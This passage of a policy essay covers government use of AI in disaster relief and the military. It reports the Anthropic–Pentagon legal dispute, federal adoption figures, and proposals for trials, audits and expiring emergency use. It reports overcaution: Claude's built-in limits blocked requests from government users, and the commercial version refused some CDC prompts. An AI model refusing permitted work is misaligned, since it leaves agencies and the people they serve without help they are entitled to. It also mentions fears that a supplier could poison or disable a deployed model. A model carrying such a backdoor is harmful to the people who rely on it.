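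The Pentagon argued that elected leaders and their appointees, not a company, should decide how the military uses its tools. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said its leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the bans. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use during a military operation. A Pentagon spokesman denied that the department wanted mass surveillance or weapons without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), from the America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in court, argues that a supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses leaves commanders unsure what they can rely on.

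Anthropic replied that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be grave. It also feared that surveillance with Claude could gather more about Americans than the user intended, and that existing law was not written for what AI can do. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions. He told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the operation in question and offered to help it switch to another supplier.

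Judge Rita Lin ruled mostly for Anthropic on August 27. Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its speech, denied it a fair process beforehand and misused a 2010 law, section 3252 of Title 10, that covers sabotage by an adversary. Lin also found the designation arbitrary and capricious. It rested entirely on a four-page memo written one business day after Hegseth announced the result. Michael had warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation, but the evidence showed that the company could not reach or change a model once the military installed it. The government then argued that Anthropic might poison a future version, but the Pentagon tests each new model before use, and on March 4 Michael had emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Lin rejected a separate claim that the president had exceeded his powers, and stressed that the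 Pentagon remains free to choose another supplier.

The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on September 25, by two votes to one, because the Pentagon had also acted under a second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view of the risk. Katsas noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The majority held that the Pentagon had acted over a contract term, not over Anthropic's political views, and that the company had a fair chance to respond.

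The judges disagreed mainly about whether a supply chain risk requires bad intent. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a trade group that backed Anthropic, explains that the majority read "manipulate" in the 2018 law to mean simply operate or control, so a company's motives don't matter. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, reading the law as aimed at deliberate subversion by deceptive means. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk once it is willing and able to enforce a restriction the department finds unreasonable.

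Henderson's reading seems a better measure of the danger named in the law, since "manipulate" ends a list that begins with sabotage. But the majority had a real practical concern. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. Nobody at Anthropic had to intervene to cause the refusals, because the limits were part of the product. A relief agency could meet the same problem during an outbreak, so it should test a model for refusals as well as errors before the emergency.

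The two rulings can both stand because they concern different laws. The government made the same argument before the appeal ruling, calling the designations "distinct agency actions", according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). Unless a higher court intervenes, FEMA could probably choose to use Claude while a military unit working beside it could not.

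On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a bipartisan group of 17 former officials supported the request, warning that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors". Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to the rehearing because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are weak evidence for a forecast. Meanwhile, the Pentagon has gone ahead with replacing Claude, so even a victory may not restore Anthropic's military business.

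### Who should set the limits?

A supplier knows best where its model fails. The maker of the damage model could refuse to let an agency use it to turn families down without an inspection, which might protect people before legislators knew of the problem. But Anthropic's ban on surveillance was only a promise in a contract, and the company could not see or stop a violation. A supplier's limit also covers only its own product, and Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised such concerns. The public did not elect any of these companies and cannot stop them from dropping a limit when a large contract is at stake.

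The executive branch knows the operation, can change rules quickly and answers to voters. It should not have to ask a company what a contract clause means during a rescue. But a clause permitting "all lawful uses" protects people only as well as the law does. The ACLU and CDT (2026), two civil liberties groups that supported Anthropic in court, argue that existing law is inadequate when AI can search the vast amount of personal data that agencies already hold. An agency's own policy can add some protection, but the officials it restrains can usually waive or rewrite it.

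Congress is the right body to set the outer limits on domestic surveillance and the use of force, because a statute binds every supplier and every later administration, and people can read it and vote on those who passed it. But Congress is slow, and may write a rule too broad for some emergencies or too narrow for the next technology. The executive should work out the details within the limits Congress sets. Congress could also bar agencies from refusing a family aid because of a remote damage estimate until a person has inspected the home, or at least examined the family's own evidence.

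Suppliers should keep the right to refuse a sale and the duty to disclose what their models cannot safely do. The government can respond to a refusal by buying from someone else, but punishing the company would give other suppliers a reason to keep quiet about their own products' faults. An agency that is never told its model misses indoor flooding, for example, will go on refusing aid to flooded families whose roofs survived.

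## Finding out what the tools do to society

A supplier can disclose only the faults it knows about. Some effects appear only after months of use and may have little to do with software errors. For example, a family may stop asking for help, or a planner may forget how to work without the tool. Critics say that agencies have adopted AI faster than anyone has studied it. This criticism is well supported for these effects on people, but less so for accuracy and speed, which researchers often measure.

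### How fast adoption has grown

Federal agencies more than doubled their use of AI from 2023 to 2024, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), which relies on a statement by the federal chief information officer. FedScoop lists roughly 700 uses in 2023 and 2,133 in 2024. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives 3,611 for 2025, up 105 percent from a 2024 count of 1,757. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts that growth at 69 percent, which matches FedScoop's final 2024 total and is probably the better figure.

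Agencies' lists of AI uses exaggerate how much use has grown. Brookings attributes part of the lists' growth to clearer reporting rules, and more agencies now submit them. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports that agencies had deployed or were piloting only 1,818 of the 3,611 listed uses. Comparing the same agencies over time avoids some of these problems and still shows growth. GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) found that listed uses at 11 agencies rose from 571 to 1,110 in a year, and that uses of generative AI, which produces text or images, rose from 32 to 282.

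Aid workers have also taken up AI quickly, mostly on their own. In the Humanitarian Leadership Academy's *How are humanitarians using artificial intelligence in 2025*, 93 percent of respondents used AI tools, but only 8 percent said their organization had integrated AI widely. Fewer than half thought AI had made work more efficient, and 38 percent thought it had led to better decisions. These are opinions, probably from people more interested in AI than most. When staff use chatbots on their own initiative, their organization may have no record of what the chatbots influenced.

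### What researchers have measured

*Human-AI Use Patterns for Decision-Making in Disaster Scenarios* (Domfeh and Dancy, 2025) reviews 51 peer-reviewed studies of how people and AI work together in disasters. Most of the results it reports concern accuracy, speed or performance in simulations. One program assigned people to temporary housing with 85 percent accuracy. An augmented-reality system that helps teams locate people through walls cut search time by 15 percent. The housing figure measures how often the program chose the category the researchers counted as correct, but not whether families could still get to work from their new homes.

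Some of the studies examined people's behavior, but only briefly. In one experiment, people rejected incorrect AI predictions 48 percent of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67 percent of the time when they had 25. This result is useful for designing a review screen, but it can't show how someone will treat the same tool after two years. Domfeh and Dancy meant to exclude purely theoretical work, yet they describe at least two of the papers they kept as conceptual, so the 51 papers contain less evidence than a reader might assume from the count. They call for long-term studies and tests in real deployments.

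SAPEA's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management* (2025), a review by European science academies for the European Commission, covers a wider range of tools. It finds that AI does well at data-heavy tasks in frequent disasters, such as forecasting floods and assessing damage from satellite images. The evidence on whether analysts and field teams adopt the tools is "relatively sparse", and SAPEA found none on how much human control different crisis uses need. The experts wrote it in less than six months, so they may have missed some studies.

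SAPEA also explains why some of this evidence is hard to collect. AI is now so common in processing satellite images that there may be no practice without AI left to compare it with. Other judgments, such as which places are most socially vulnerable, have no correct answer to test against. In Burkina Faso, researchers used two methods to rank communes by social vulnerability from the same data. Many communes that ranked among the most vulnerable under one method ranked among the least vulnerable under the other, so the choice of method could change where aid goes.

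The interviews by Ali and colleagues help explain why long-term evidence is scarce. Seven of their 15 participants described a gap between everyday use of AI and what their organizations needed to run it reliably, and many projects never got past the pilot stage. A humanitarian manager worried about "missing vulnerable populations". The interviews are good evidence of what managers fear, but not of how often those fears come true, because the researchers did not interview aid recipients and found their participants through a network of organizations they already worked with.

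*Operationalizing AI for Good* (Abilov, Zhang and Lamba, 2025), which describes helping an aid organization deploy a language model, also reports "comparatively very little published work" on how such models perform in real use. But comparing the 51 studies with the 3,611 federal uses would be misleading, because most of those uses have nothing to do with disasters and the review covered only one kind of research. The studies of cash aid in Bangladesh, which followed households for months, show that researchers can measure effects on people when someone plans for it.

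### What usually goes unmeasured

Researchers often report how much data a system processed but not whom it helped. After the 2023 earthquakes in Türkiye and Syria, a team from the Qatar Computing Research Institute processed over 94 million tweets and 3.6 million images within a month, according to *AI-Driven Disaster Response and Displacement Monitoring* (2026). The study covers only Türkiye, because little social media data was available from Syria. A responder who relied on such a system could easily overlook people with the least internet access.

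Other researchers recognize this problem but leave it for later. *CrisiSense-RAG* (2026), which describes a system that estimates disaster damage partly from tweets, says future work should examine whether the system underrepresents communities that use social media less. Manzini and colleagues say that whether emergency managers distribute drones fairly among neighborhoods is outside the scope of their study. Engineers have to limit a study somewhere, but agencies that use these tools still need answers. If crews keep going where data are plentiful, they will also collect more data there, and later models may underrepresent other places even more.

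A tool's logs also don't show who avoided the agency because of it. SAPEA reviews some warnings from the pandemic. Contact-tracing apps that used Bluetooth often raised false alarms, and people stopped using them. South Korean officials published the movements, age and gender of people with the virus without their names, but other citizens identified some of them, who then suffered harm and stigma. Quarantine apps in several countries wrongly reported people for breaking the rules, which led to in-person checks. None of these was a disaster relief tool, but a family that had such an experience might hesitate to give its address to another government app.

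The loss of skills that Ringquist and Thompson fear is also easy to overlook. SAPEA warns that heavy reliance on language models can erode critical thinking and situational awareness, but it draws on general research because so little research covers crises.

Agencies often don't record what they learn about a tool, even about its accuracy. GAO reports that FEMA officials told the supplier of their geospatial damage tool that the model had trouble distinguishing types of dwelling. They also expected errors in regions unlike those in the training images. They documented none of this feedback, and FEMA extended its use of the supplier for another 12 months. By February 2026, DHS had reported that FEMA had retired the tool. Without a record of these faults, the next office to buy a similar tool may have to rediscover them.

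GAO found that none of the four agencies whose purchases it examined, including DHS and the Department of Defense, systematically collected such lessons. All four agreed to start, and DHS planned to update its guidance by July 2026.

Agencies can also keep a tool after the event that justified it, as the National Guard Bureau wanted to do with Maven after the World Cup. That may be sensible, but few agencies publish who still has access six months later, or for what purpose.

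### Studying a tool without delaying relief

An agency can study most of these effects without delaying aid, but it has to prepare before the storm season. Once a flood begins, staff won't have time to write a questionnaire, and officials who have seen early results may choose the measure that makes the tool look best. The agency, the responders and an outside research team should agree in writing beforehand on the main question, the outcomes to measure, the rules for stopping the study and who may see the data.

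The tool can then run alongside normal planning, receiving live data and making recommendations that the planners don't see. Researchers later examine the cases where its recommendations differed from the planners' decisions. This can reveal software crashes, missing data and impossible routes at little risk, but not what would have happened if trucks had followed the tool's plan. As in a trial of a damage model, someone outside the planning team should still watch the output during the flood, so that they can pass any useful warning to the planners in time.

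To measure the effect on people, the agency can introduce the tool in some districts before others and choose the order by lottery. Trainers can rarely reach every district at once, so some would have to wait anyway. If officials chose the order themselves, they would probably start with the best-staffed districts, which might have done better even without the tool.

Once a tool is in use, auditors should check a random sample of its outputs. Complaints are no substitute, because they miss people who have no working phone or don't know whom to call. If auditors check 300 recommendations, ten a day for 30 days, and find 15 errors, the true error rate is probably between 3 and 8 percent. A sudden rise in errors would suggest that the data or the software had changed.

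Only a survey can reach people who stayed away from the aid agency. *AI is revolutionizing everything. Why do evaluations still look the same* (2026), from the Berlin think tank GPPi, argues that AI can support much of an evaluation, but that consulting affected people requires human researchers, ideally from the country concerned. Interviewers should not wear a uniform or work for the office that decides on aid. They should choose households from a list of addresses, because the agency's list of recipients will not include people who stayed away.

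### A trial of a supply-routing tool

Suppose a state wants to know whether a tool that recommends destinations and routes for water trucks gets water to people sooner. Researchers sort 24 flood-prone counties into 12 pairs of neighbors on the same river, so that a flood will usually hit both. They toss a coin to decide which county in each pair gets the tool first. In the first season, the tool runs in every county, but planners don't see its recommendations. In the second, one county in each pair uses it while the other plans as usual. If the results are good, all 24 counties use it in the third.

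Researchers compare the two neighboring counties during the same flood, because floods differ and comparing a county with its own past would be misleading. Each county must keep its own trucks during the second season. Otherwise the tool could send the neighbor's trucks to the county that uses it, and that county would look better partly because the neighbor did worse. Because of this rule, the trial can't measure how well the tool divides trucks between counties.

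The main outcome is the number of hours between when a town's water supply fails and when the first delivery arrives. In both counties, the start time should come from the water utility's records, because the tool's records would omit any town it had missed. Residents should confirm that the water arrived. Officials could not give this kind of measure for Maven after Hurricane Helene.

An average is not enough. Suppose the tool cuts the wait from 10 hours to 6 in 90 towns, but raises it from 15 to 21 in ten towns without phone service:

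Average before: (90 × 10 + 10 × 15) ÷ 100 = 10.5 hours

Average after: (90 × 6 + 10 × 21) ÷ 100 = 7.5 hours

The average wait falls by three hours, but the towns that already waited longest now wait even longer. The protocol should therefore let the state keep the tool only if the average wait falls and the wait does not increase for the slowest tenth of towns.

The trial should also answer questions that delivery times cannot:

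| Question | What researchers record | When |
|---|---|---|
| Do people avoid asking for help? | Households that needed water but did not ask for it, and their reasons | Two months after the flood |
| Do people trust the responders? | Answers to the same questions in both counties | Before the season and after the flood |
| Do planners lose skills? | The quality of routes they plan by hand in an exercise | Before the tool arrives, then every year |
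| Does the tool stay or spread? | Who has access, to which data and for what purpose | Six and twelve months after the flood |

The number of counties matters more than the number of interviews. Suppose a flood hits six pairs and researchers interview 50 households in each of the 12 counties. Those 600 households are not fully independent, because people in one county depend on the same roads and officials. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the sample by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of households per county and ρ measures how similar households within a county are. If ρ is 0.05, the 600 interviews are worth about as much as 174 independent ones:

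600 ÷ (1 + 49 × 0.05) = 600 ÷ 3.45 ≈ 174

Spreading the same 600 interviews over 24 counties would raise the effective sample size to about 273. A single flood may not reach 24 counties, so states should use the same protocol and combine their results.

Nobody should go without water for the sake of the comparison. If a town in either county has had no delivery 24 hours after its supply failed, a named official should send a truck, even if the plan does not include one. These extra deliveries will make the difference between the counties look smaller, but researchers can report how often each county needed one.

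### The cost of waiting

An emergency manager could object that people may die even in this trial, because every county goes without the tool for one season and half of them for two. If the tool works, it might have saved someone in that time. SAPEA describes a similar loss in the Netherlands, where political procedures delayed a contact-tracing app that was technically ready, and the app ended up having little effect.

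But the objection holds only if the tool works, because an early start does not save lives if the tool sends help to the wrong place. In 2020, researchers reviewed more than 700 AI models for COVID-19. According to SAPEA, the vast majority of the chest-scan models that reviewers assessed had a high risk of bias. Some were trained on positive cases from one setting and negative cases from another, so they may have learned to recognize the setting instead of the disease. Developers often skipped thorough validation, and some groups of patients came to harm.

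How long an agency waits before using a tool should depend on how well people are coping without it. After the 2015 earthquake in Nepal, the relief organization Rescue Global used AI to sort and locate large numbers of unverified reports. SAPEA credits the deployment with helping to save a number of lives, but gives no count and no comparison. An agency can reasonably use a tool at once when staff cannot keep up and people are dying, provided it keeps logs and audits random outputs from the first day. A county whose dispatchers already route trucks well loses much less by waiting a season.

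Secrecy can also block research. Agencies have good reasons to hide some information, such as troop locations or the names on a watchlist, but other obstacles come from contracts. GAO reports that FEMA could not share its damage tool's outputs with state and federal partners because it had not obtained the data rights. FEMA bought another tool, which helped write hazard plans, through an existing contract that did not let it require testing after the purchase. Agencies should secure the rights to share outputs and require testing before they sign a contract. The budget office's memo on buying AI, M-25-22, also says that independent evaluations should use test data that the supplier cannot see.

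Researchers with security clearances can study a secret tool, and the agency can publish their methods and overall results later. Secrecy is a weak excuse for not studying relief tools, since the Army ran Maven on an unclassified network after Hurricane Helene. Researchers can also study some of the most important questions without access to the software. For example, a university can ask families whether they avoided a shelter because they feared immigration agents, even if DHS refuses to discuss its systems.

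### End dates for emergency use

An agency that uses a tool before its effects are known should decide at the start when permission to use it will end. *Transforming in Contact* (Samuel, 2026) proposes reviews at fixed intervals, for example after 30, 90 and 180 days. Agencies would keep logs that reveal any tampering, give inspectors general and congressional committees access, and set thresholds for suspending a tool. The proposal covers AI and autonomous systems in general, but the intervals would suit disaster relief, where the most urgent work often lasts weeks and recovery lasts months.

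Emergency permission to use a tool should expire unless a named official renews it in writing, because a tool with only a review date can keep running when nobody carries out the review. After 30 days, the official should confirm that the emergency continues and that staff still use the tool only for its original purpose. After 90 days, the official should also consider the audit results and any complaints. After 180 days, emergency permission should end for good, and staff should stop using the tool unless it passes the ordinary tests.

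Ending a tool's use means closing accounts, cutting data feeds and making the deletions agreed on before the storm. The logs should remain, because researchers may need them a year later. If permission expires in the middle of a rescue, the official could extend it by a few days.

Officials may come to sign renewals out of habit. To make that harder, the agency should publish each renewal with the new evidence behind it and require fresh permission for any new purpose. A fixed deadline for evidence also gives officials a reason to pay for the surveys and audits early.
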